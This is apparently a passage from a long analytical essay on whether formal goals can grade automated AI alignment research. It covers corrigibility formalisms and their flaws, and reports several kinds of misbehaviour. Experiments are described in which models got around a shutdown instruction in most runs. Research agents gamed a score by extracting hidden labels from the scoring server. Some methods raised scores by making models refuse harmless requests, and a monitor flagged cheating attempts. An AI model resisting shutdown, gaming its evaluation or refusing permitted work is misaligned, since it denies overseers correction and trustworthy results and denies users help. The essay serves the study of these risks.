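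Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem remains true, but it assumes that the AI's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct, an assumption that belongs in W in the notation W, S ⊢ R. People mostly need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, and then this assumption is likely to be false too. Carey therefore suggested a small, verified shutdown module that would work even if the programmers had made large mistakes elsewhere. A contributor to *cirl corrigibility is fragile*, a LessWrong discussion, replied that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. That is fair, but a valid proof alone would not show a grader how fragile the method was.

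### Harms's measure of power

Max Harms, also of MIRI, has argued that an AI should have corrigibility as its only goal. Harms (2024), in *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility*, warned that it is hard to capture exactly the right thing in mathematics, and preferred a simple concept that people can point to. But Harms also proposed a formula that June. The AI would maximise people's power, meaning roughly how far outcomes follow from people's choices. In a simplified form,

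Power = E[v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w))].

In the formula, w is the person's actual values and v is another set of values, both drawn at random from the same distribution. The function f takes the person's actual values and the values their actions express, in that order, and gives the outcome that the AI brings about. The term v(…) is how good an outcome is according to v. The formula therefore compares how good the outcome is, according to v, when the person acts on v and when the person acts on w. An obedient AI should get a high score, because under such an AI the person's actions make a big difference to the outcome.

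The fault is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and rates the preferred drink 10, the other drink 0 and a catastrophe −100. An obedient AI serves whatever the person asks for. A destructive AI causes a catastrophe if the request matches the person's real preference, and otherwise serves the requested drink.

| | Obedient AI | Destructive AI |
|---|---|---|
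| v and w are the same (half the time) | 10 − 10 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| v and w are different (half the time) | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−100) = 110 |
| Average | 5 | 55 |

The destructive AI scores 11 times as high. The catastrophe cancels out in the first row and counts in the AI's favour in the second, because of the minus sign. In real life, people who want tea usually ask for it, so the AI would cause the catastrophe.

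Harms found this flaw the following year while working on a toy problem, and reported that none of the other researchers who read the proposal seemed to have noticed it. Deleting the second term would remove the reward for catastrophes, but the AI might then gather power when a person's instructions were unclear, until it knew what they wanted. Harms recommended keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale.

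Researchers had seen this type of fault before. The reference page *utility indifference* explains that an earlier indifference formula also subtracted a scoring function, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein found it flawed. The page's lesson is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

Harms still favours the goal behind the formula. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control it. Few readers would interpret that objective as calling for catastrophes, but an AI that maximised the formula would have caused them.

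### Nayebi's ranked scores

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) rewards the AI directly for deferring, so deference doesn't depend on the AI calculating whether it is worthwhile. The agent receives five scores, listed here from largest weight to smallest: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no task reward can outweigh a safety score.

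In the off-switch game above, every task reward is between −20 and 20, so weights of 110, 80, 60, 50 and 1 can meet Nayebi's conditions. The agent gets +110 for waiting and −110 for acting at once, a difference of 220. When the human errs 30% of the time, waiting lowers the agent's task reward by only 7 − 5.7 = 1.3, so it waits. Nayebi proved that in a single round the best policy always waits, and that small errors in learning the scores cause only a small probability of failure.

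An agent that always waits needs approval for every action. If it takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs ten seconds to approve each one, the approvals take almost 28 hours of work a day. Carey had similarly objected that making indifferent agents defer would defeat the purpose of giving an AI autonomy.

The truthfulness score is also a weaker requirement than it seems. It is +1 if every message the agent sends is true and −1 otherwise, so an agent that sends no messages gets +1, for the same reason that an if-then statement counts as true when its "if" part is false. Such an agent could ask for approval without mentioning a danger that only it can see.

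The score for keeping the switch usable had a more basic fault. In the July 2025 version, the switch counted as working if a press by the human led to a shutdown state, but every state that followed a press was defined as a shutdown state. The switch therefore counted as working even if someone had cut its wires and the agent carried on. The score was always 0, its best possible value, and the theorem that the agent preserves access to the switch was true whatever the agent did. The specification was vacuous, like the one that let Submission C pass.

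In Nayebi's February 2026 version, the state of the world includes whether the agent is on or off, and only states in which it is off count as shutdown. Nayebi also changed the baseline for measuring the agent's effects. The earlier version compared the result of an action with a frozen world, so an agent could lose points for changes that would have happened anyway. The newer version compares the result with what would happen if the agent did nothing.

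Nayebi's theorem about agents that act over many rounds has conditions that few useful agents could meet. In the 2025 version, γ is the agent's discount factor, so a reward one round later counts γ times as much. M is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by the largest possible task reward. The theorem requires three safety margins to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ). One of these margins is smaller than the fourth weight, while M is more than four times that weight. So γ/(1 − γ) has to be less than 1/8, which means γ has to be less than 1/9, but an agent that plans ahead needs a γ close to 1.

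The bound on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.1, the bound is about 1.1 billion times as large for ten rounds as for one. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is weaker still. It holds only if the worst expected task result is at least as good as the best possible result, and if the two are equal, the formula allows no error.

Nayebi does state some limits clearly. One proposition shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, so the guarantee of benefit also assumes a vigilant human, who switches the agent off whenever the human's evidence suggests that its action is harmful. Another proposition shows that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. That result doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents, and Nayebi shows that checking a limited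 number of steps is feasible.

Soares and colleagues objected to approaches of this kind ten years earlier. If an agent has a reason to deceive people, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to search for ways of misleading them that don't meet the penalty's definition of deception. They compared adding such a penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Nayebi's large weights ensure that the penalty strongly affects the agent's choices, but they don't make the definition more complete.

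### Agents that ignore how long they will run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

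Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this leaves out the effect of the request itself. A dog that wants to eat something it has found may still drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an AI that cares about human preferences has a further reason to comply. This is a good reply for an AI with roughly correct beliefs and some concern for people, but the AI with Carey's sign error ignores the request.

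Thornley's solution is to give an agent preferences only between histories of the same length. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin if it is shut down early and 100 coins if it is shut down late, and it can spend one coin to make early shutdown less likely. An ordinary agent would probably pay. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because it compares short histories only with short ones and long histories only with long ones, and paying would leave it with one coin fewer in each. For the same reason, it wouldn't spend a coin to repair a broken shutdown switch, although Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents to tend to do so.

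Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026, in small grid-shaped worlds where pressing a button delays shutdown. As Thorstad describes it, they measured

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's history has length l. The measure is highest when every available length is equally likely. A second measure, Usefulness, compares the number of coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a history of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

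Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on both measures and still perform badly. In the example with 1 coin and 100 coins, such an agent runs for a long time in only half of cases, so it collects 50.5 coins on average when it could have had 100. Cullen and colleagues knew that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. The agent also delays its shutdown half the time, which an operator might not expect from an agent with a perfect score.

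A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *why corrigibility is hard and important*, objects that the formal problems make basically no difference to how agents based on language models behave. The experiments Thorstad reviews give mixed evidence on this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models, partway through a series of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Clear instructions worked better in these experiments than the mathematics might suggest, but the task was harmless and the models had little to gain by resisting.

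### How the faults would have affected grades

The record only partly supports the first premise. People have written formal definitions of corrigibility, but none captures everything Soares and colleagues asked for. If people had graded research against one of these definitions, valid proofs would have earned bad systems good grades until somebody found the fault in the definition.

| Definition or result | What could have passed | Who showed or corrected the fault | How long it took |
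|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | An agent that builds machines nobody can stop | Soares and colleagues | About five years from Armstrong's proposal |
| Off-switch game | An AI with a sign error in its goal | Carey | About ten months |
| Power measure | An AI that causes a catastrophe when people ask for what they want | Harms | Until the following year |
| First definition of a working switch | An agent with a disconnected switch | Nayebi, in a revised definition | About seven months |
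| Neutrality and Usefulness | An agent that collects half the coins it could | Cullen and colleagues, and later Thorstad | Known from the start |

Longer proofs would not have fixed the faults in these five proposals. The off-switch game failed on the third premise because its theorem relied on an assumption that a programming error could make false. The other four failed on the second premise because their mathematics specified something other than what people wanted.

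Exact definitions made the faults much easier to find. Once indifference to the off switch was written as a formula, Soares and colleagues could show what would go wrong with a simple coin-toss example, without anyone building a dangerous AI. In English, "the AI should be indifferent to its off switch" sounds sensible, and a critic could argue about it for years. A precisely stated fault also shows which grades to reconsider. After the discovery about heavy machinery, for example, graders could have rechecked only the cases involving agents that build other machines.

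The time it took to find a fault depended on who was looking. Harms's formula had a fault that a table with two drinks can expose, but its other readers missed it. A new definition with no known faults may have had few careful readers. These definitions are also only a few lines long and concern a single property, so readers of a complete goal specification would have far more to check.

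## Specifications written by AI and measures optimised by AI

Experts took months or years to find some of the faults in definitions of corrigibility that were only a few lines long. AI agents produce research much faster, so people may want them to write the formal goals too. Agents would then both write the goals and try to score well against them. The argument's fifth premise is that a grade stays valid when AI systems optimise for it.

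Nobody has yet graded agents against a formal goal for AI. The closest evidence comes from studies of language models writing specifications for ordinary software, and from experiments in which agents tried to raise an exact score on an alignment problem.

### How well AI writes specifications

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attaches formal specifications to 500 real issues from software projects. In one issue, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's frame to contain every point and touch the outermost point on each side.

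An AI agent wrote these reference specifications with a great deal of help, because it could see the correct fix, the faulty code and the tests. Each specification then had to accept the correct fix, reject the faulty code, and withstand attempts by AI auditors to write wrong programs that it would accept.

Ma and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to resolve the issues without seeing the fixes. Unaided, it resolved 85% of them, meaning its code passed the hidden tests. With the correct formal specification, it resolved 95%. When it had to write its own specification first, it did no better than it had unaided, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of the rejected specifications constrained only part of the required behaviour.

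The audit rejected 92% of specifications from issues the agent failed to resolve and 51% from issues it resolved. Both rates are above the 44% rejection rate implied by the 56% pass rate, so they must describe a different set of specifications. They still suggest that bad specifications and failed fixes tend to occur together.

The study also supports the case for proof, because about a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test still behaved wrongly on some input. But Ma and colleagues could produce good specifications because they already had a correct fix for every issue, and nobody has the equivalent for an AI's goals.

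#### Proofs of very little

Programs can pass verification at a high rate even without a useful specification. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer writes a postcondition stating what must be true when the program finishes, and the verifier tries to prove it. Without a postcondition, the verifier still checks a few things, such as whether the program ever finishes.

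Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used an earlier team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 short programming problems in Dafny, ten times each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, only 5.3% had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the separate specification. The example in the earlier team's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was following its instructions. The 99.1% should not be read as the share of programs proven correct. The 1.9% is not the share of meaningful proofs either, since a postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate definition.

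Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any program that lacks such a reference. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. A failure could come from a specification that missed part of the requirement, an error in the tests, or an error in the translation out of Dafny.

#### Specifications that copy the program's mistakes

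Many tests of AI-written specifications use only correct programs, even though verification is supposed to find out whether a program is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. Three language models read the contest problem and one of the programs, without being told whether it was correct, and wrote a specification. For a wrong program, a faithful specification should make verification fail.

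Some of the wrong programs passed because their specifications were either weak or misled. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list but returns the last one, so for 3, 5, 4 it returns 4. A weak specification might require only that the result is in the list, which allows both 4 and the correct answer, 5. A misled specification might require the result to be the last number, so the faulty program would pass and a correct one would fail. Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds by running each specification on up to 40 test cases and counting how often it accepted wrong results and rejected right ones.

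They also had the model work out the requirement before it looked at the program, and had another model judge the result, but this didn't fully solve the problem. A language model reasoning about the program in ordinary language, without a formal specification, was better at predicting whether the program met its requirement. This casts doubt on the premise that formal checks are more reliable than direct judgement, at least when an AI has to write the specification.

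In alignment research, an agent that has designed a training method and then writes the goal used to grade it may describe what the method does instead of what people wanted, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat.

#### Difficulties in scoring specifications

Scores for AI-written specifications can be too low as well as too high. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote specifications for 164 problems. A specification passed if it could be proved to accept every correct output in the tests and no model could prove that it accepted a wrong one. The best model's specifications passed on 46 problems and the worst model's on two. But even when experts wrote the specifications, there were only 50 problems for which the best prover could show that all the correct outputs were accepted. The low scores therefore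 partly reflect how hard the proofs were.

Testing only outputs has the opposite fault. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, deliberately built a specification that accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one in the tests, but whose input condition excluded every input it was supposed to cover. A program could satisfy it without doing anything useful, just as Submission C satisfied the stop-signal specification by never receiving a signal.

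An AI has already proved a misstated mathematical problem. In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by the company Harmonic, a Lean version of a problem that Paul Erdős had posed about sums of powers. The Lean statement was weaker than the original because it had "equals 1" instead of "at least 1". Alexeev corrected this, and Aristotle proved the corrected version too. But Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left a key condition out of two of the three papers in which he posed the problem, and that without it the answer followed from a known result, so Aristotle had solved the easier version. As with the Navier–Stokes problem, the proof was valid, but it took people who knew the subject to notice which question it answered.

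### Nine agents and one score

Agents can also exploit a measure that people wrote. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Researchers train a strong model on a weak model's labels, which are often wrong, and hope the strong model will outperform the weak one.

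Their measure of success was "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (m − w) / (s − w).

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and m is its accuracy after training with the method under test. If w is 60%, s is 80% and m is 75%, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between w and s, so its PGR is 0.75.

The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. They invented their own methods, ran the experiments and shared what they found.

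#### Transfer to other tasks

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to new tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47, about double the human baseline, on judging code. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues' full account says it was one with a PGR of 0.78. The method relied on the model's own opinions, and the researchers suspect it failed because they tried only a simple way of getting them. The agents' methods could still work on large models despite this one failure,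 but a PGR of 0.97 on small models is no evidence that they will.

#### Four ways to game the score

The agents found several ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with better supervision:

- On maths, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer.
- On code, an agent ran the programs on tests and read off which ones worked.
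- Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Some agents extracted correct labels from the server that calculated their scores. An agent changed its prediction for one example, left the rest alone and checked whether the score rose.

Anthropic detected and disqualified the maths and code entries. The researchers had predicted none of the four exploits, and when they patched the experiment, the agents found new ones. Limiting how often an agent could request a score stopped the exploits only when the limit was about ten requests in hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents budgeted their requests and used the same exploits.

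Grading by proof would prevent some of this. A proof's validity doesn't change between submissions, so agents couldn't exploit luck, and there would be no secret labels to extract. But the maths and code exploits would still work. The researchers wanted the strong model to learn from a weak teacher, but the formula for PGR doesn't depend on how the model gets its answers, so an agent that found the right answers another way satisfied it exactly. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats this type of gaming as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents.

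### Ten failures and a test the agents never saw

Anthropic's August experiments used stronger safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. The share of the gap that a method closed on a benchmark was

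(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, its geometric mean is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be about 27%. An agent therefore couldn't do well by neglecting one of the benchmarks.

The agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. Another AI read the code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

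For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

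#### What the held-out benchmark and audits added

For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark and never told the agents about it. The method that ranked first on the agents' own benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. This is good evidence that the agents had learned more than how to pass particular tests, although each held-out benchmark tested for the same type of misbehaviour as the agents' own benchmarks.

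Chen and colleagues then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the methods they chose. For that they used an audit with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents a situation and talks to the model, and a judge scores the model's worst behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, and the results also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

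The audits also showed a limit. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking. The scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Position in the agents' ranking | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
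| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The models became much safer from the bottom of the ranking to the middle. From there to the top, the audit scores changed very little, although the agents' own score kept rising. With only four methods for each failure, Chen and colleagues can't tell why. The benchmarks may have stopped being a useful guide to safety, the small models may have been close to their limit, or safety may still have been improving too slowly to detect. Judged by the agents' score alone, the top method would have looked much better than the middle one.

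The models also became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The agents' score didn't include this ability, and the separate check on it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 using only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model had an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is more encouraging than the April trial on a production model, but it wasn't an independent test, because the agents had optimised against the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score.

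### When a proxy can be gamed

A mathematical result helps explain why an approximate measure is so hard to make safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider an AI that chooses a policy, which is a rule for how to act in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under a proxy, and J₂(π) the total under the true reward, which expresses what people want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

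J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An AI can then move from π to π′ and improve its score while making things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a higher score never means a worse result.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

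Allowing the robot to act at random changes this. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which scores 1 on both measures. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. It scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

#### The theorem and its conditions

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If an AI can choose any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies as the true reward does (unless the true reward is the same for every policy). The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

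The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s and F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to take that action there, with later occasions usually counting for less. If F can vary slightly in every possible direction, two different rankings always leave some small change that raises one sum and lowers the other. For the same reason, it doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly the best under the proxy, since those can vary slightly too.

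Skalse and colleagues also proved, however, that if the AI has only a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails when the policies' values of F all lie on one straight line.

The 2026 paper also considers an AI whose reward is right but whose model of the world is wrong. The AI can exploit such a model if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. This is again almost unavoidable when the AI can choose among all policies, and with a wrong world model, even limiting it to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety. A false assumption about the environment may therefore be harder to make harmless than an imperfect goal. However, the paper proves that the error stays below a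 chosen limit if the AI plans only a short way ahead.

#### Whether it applies to a formal goal

The first theorem applies if the formal goal and what people want can both be written as rewards of this type, and an AI can choose among all policies. A goal that only approximates what people want would then rank some policies wrongly. The theorem doesn't cover goals like Kosoy and Appel's, because an agent that plans for the worst case doesn't add up rewards in this way.

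Grading research is closer to the finite case, because agents submit a limited number of designs. But the second theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists. Its proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, and anyone who had the true reward wouldn't need a proxy.

The definition of a hackable measure still applies to any grade. In the stop-signal example, Submission A stopped in every test but failed because it had no proof. Submission C passed, although people would prefer A. That one pair is enough to make the grade hackable. Almost any grade that requires a proof will have such pairs, because some good designs will lack proofs and any fault in the goal will let some bad designs through.

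A hackable measure can still be useful. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts pairs of policies that an AI might never find. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a policy that solves climate change, so it doesn't matter if the proxy ranks that policy too low. They also noted that people had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a more limited guarantee that compares only a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward.

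How much the gap matters probably depends on how capable the AI is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable AI causes a catastrophe when it maximises a proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If people limit the AI's capabilities enough, even a proxy with little information about it can improve on the present situation. A formal goal that works well for grading today's agents could therefore fail with more capable ones.

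### Defences against gaming

Anyone who grades research against an imperfect goal can add safeguards, and the two Anthropic studies give some idea of how well they work.

#### Hidden tests

In August the held-out benchmarks and audits confirmed that the agents' methods worked beyond the tests they had optimised. In April a hidden test would have helped less, because the exploits also worked on Wen and colleagues' separate, harder test data for maths and code. For example, the most common answer to a maths problem is often right in a new set of problems too. A hidden test has to differ from the original in whatever feature the agent is exploiting, and people may not know in advance what that feature is.

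Graders could hide part of a formal goal in the same way. For example, they could ask agents to prove that a system halts when it receives a signal, while privately testing whether it halts when the operator sends one. Submission C would pass the proof check but fail the test. But the graders would have to think of the second property themselves, and they couldn't ask agents for a proof of it without revealing it.

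#### Several measures at once

Chen and colleagues directly tested whether using several benchmarks helps. When agents optimised only one benchmark for stopping a model from following hidden instructions, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another (−11.9%).

They repeated this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model. Three teams of agents each optimised a different benchmark. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but on average their methods made almost no difference on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. Many of the highest-scoring methods worked by making the model refuse more requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.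 The share of harmless requests that a model answered fell as low as 6%.

Evaluations should measure what an agent might sacrifice as well as what it should improve. A formal goal could similarly require an agent both to halt on command and to do its job, which would rule out an agent that never starts. Each extra requirement closes a loophole that somebody has thought of, but it also makes the goal longer and gives people more to validate.

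#### Inspection by people

People can read the winning methods. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' ideas than coming up with them would have taken. Chen and colleagues made agents write a short paper about each method before seeing its results, so that the agents couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also had an AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts. It flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others had imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. They warn, however, that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the figure excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

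Inspection brings back the human judgement that a formal goal was supposed to replace, but people would have much less to judge. They could read ten winning designs instead of 1,601 and look for ways a design satisfies the goal without doing what they wanted. This works only while they can understand the designs. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes agents that game a fixed evaluation from agents that weaken the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess. Its analysis of the second kind is a conjecture, but a grade that rewards only valid proofs gives agents no reason to keep their designs simple.

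#### Separate authors

Wang and colleagues' results are a good reason not to let an agent write the specification for its own work. The author of a formal goal should finish it before seeing the designs it will be used to grade, and the agents that submit designs shouldn't be able to change it, so that no one can copy a particular design's mistakes into the goal.

A separate author can still leave something out of the formal goal. If the author and the designer are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same things, and the designer may easily guess where the goal is weak. A separate agent might be more useful as an attacker, like Ma and colleagues' AI auditors. People could reward one group of agents for finding useless or dangerous designs that pass the formal goal, before another group starts to optimise for the grade. This would improve the goal, provided that people can recognise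 the bad designs.

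## Which alignment research a formal goal could grade

Hidden tests and hostile reviewers could make a formal goal harder to game, but it would still apply only to AI systems. The argument's sixth premise is that enough alignment research produces something the goal can grade. Many alignment researchers produce other things, such as theorems, ways of testing models or explanations of what happens inside them.

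### Carlsmith's three classes

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

In number-go-up research, people only have to check whether a metric improved. Reducing how often a model flatters its users is an example.

In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether its predictions come true. Much experimental alignment research is normal science, such as the discovery that models trained to write insecure code also misbehave in unrelated ways. Carlsmith also counts mathematics as normal science, because people have reliable ways of checking it.

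Conceptual research relies on thinking and argument because neither experiments nor formal methods can settle its questions by the time people need the answers. Philosophy is a typical example. Alignment researchers do conceptual work when they describe new threats, plan overall strategies or try to define "agent" mathematically.

Whether research counts as conceptual in this sense depends on the available checks, not on how much original thought the work took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

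A formal goal would make some conceptual questions easier to check. For example, whether a design is safe would become a mathematical question, to the extent that the goal captures safety. But Carlsmith lists formalising concepts as conceptual research, so nobody could grade the work of writing the goal by proof.

He recommends automating the checkable research first and using it to help with the rest. People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker record of judging philosophy. Once agents can do experimental research as well as top human experts, they could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those readers. They could also train an AI on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that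 people can still grade, which would give evidence about how it will do on problems that nobody can grade.

### Doubts about feedback for conceptual work

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that normal science depends on conceptual thinking too. The reader had found estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, and thought the shorter figure measures how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells. Repeating the experiment would give the same number, so someone has to question what it measures. An AI trained only on experimental and mathematical feedback might never learn to question measurements in this way.

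Carlsmith replied that people could test this explanation once an AI had proposed it. The reader pointed out that people can usually check an AI's report that a paper overlooks a particular idea, but can't check a report that it overlooks nothing. Rewarding an AI for each insight that people can verify therefore doesn't reveal how many it failed to mention. The reader doubted that a suitable training signal would be easy to design, and expected heavy training on any such signal to teach the AI to game it. Someone else suggested the lower standard of noticing important ideas about as often as human researchers do. Carlsmith thought the difficulty was much the same as in other sciences, as long as the AI wasn't scheming.

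A formal goal would partly answer the objection, because a proof that a system meets the goal in every case also shows that no case is missing. But the proof covers only cases that the goal can describe, and the overlooked idea may be one that the goal's author never had.

Another reader questioned the step from easier problems to harder ones. An AI that does well on research people can judge may have learned what is good, or only what looks good to people. An AI that learned one could get the same results as an AI that learned the other on every problem people can grade, but different results on problems people can't.

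Carlsmith also takes some comfort from commercial pressure, since companies that want AI to cure cancer will have to learn how to judge difficult research. A third reader disagreed, arguing that companies could automate much of the economy without learning how to evaluate research. For example, an investor could give an AI $100,000 and reward it only after it had made $1 billion and a year of checks had found nothing illegal. The investor wouldn't need to judge any of the AI's individual decisions.

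Grading work by its final result seems right when that result is clear and people can safely wait for it, but alignment research may lack such a result. A proof that a system meets a formal goal could provide one, because checking a proof harms nobody. That is a good reason to want a formal goal, even if it can grade only the last step of a project.

### Five kinds of research output

For each kind of output, the table lists what someone would have to prove to connect it with a formal goal, and what people rely on now.

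| Output | What someone would have to prove | Evidence people use now |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Systems that satisfy its conditions meet the goal, and real systems satisfy those conditions | A proof, and expert opinion on whether the result matters |
| Training method | Every model it can produce meets the goal, or all but a small share do | Benchmarks and audits |
| Interpretability finding | A model with the internal feature in question meets the goal | Experiments that alter the feature |
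| Evaluation | Every model that passes the test meets the goal | Results on models with known faults, and judgement |
| Overall safety assessment | The model meets the goal under stated assumptions, and the probability of those assumptions is right | Judgement about all the evidence together |

#### Theorems and training methods

A proof checker can confirm a theorem without a formal goal, but the goal would help people decide whether the theorem is useful. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch theorem could support a proof that people can switch off a real AI, but only if someone showed that the theorem's assumptions hold in practice. Until then, the theorem could be an essential step toward that proof or a dead end.

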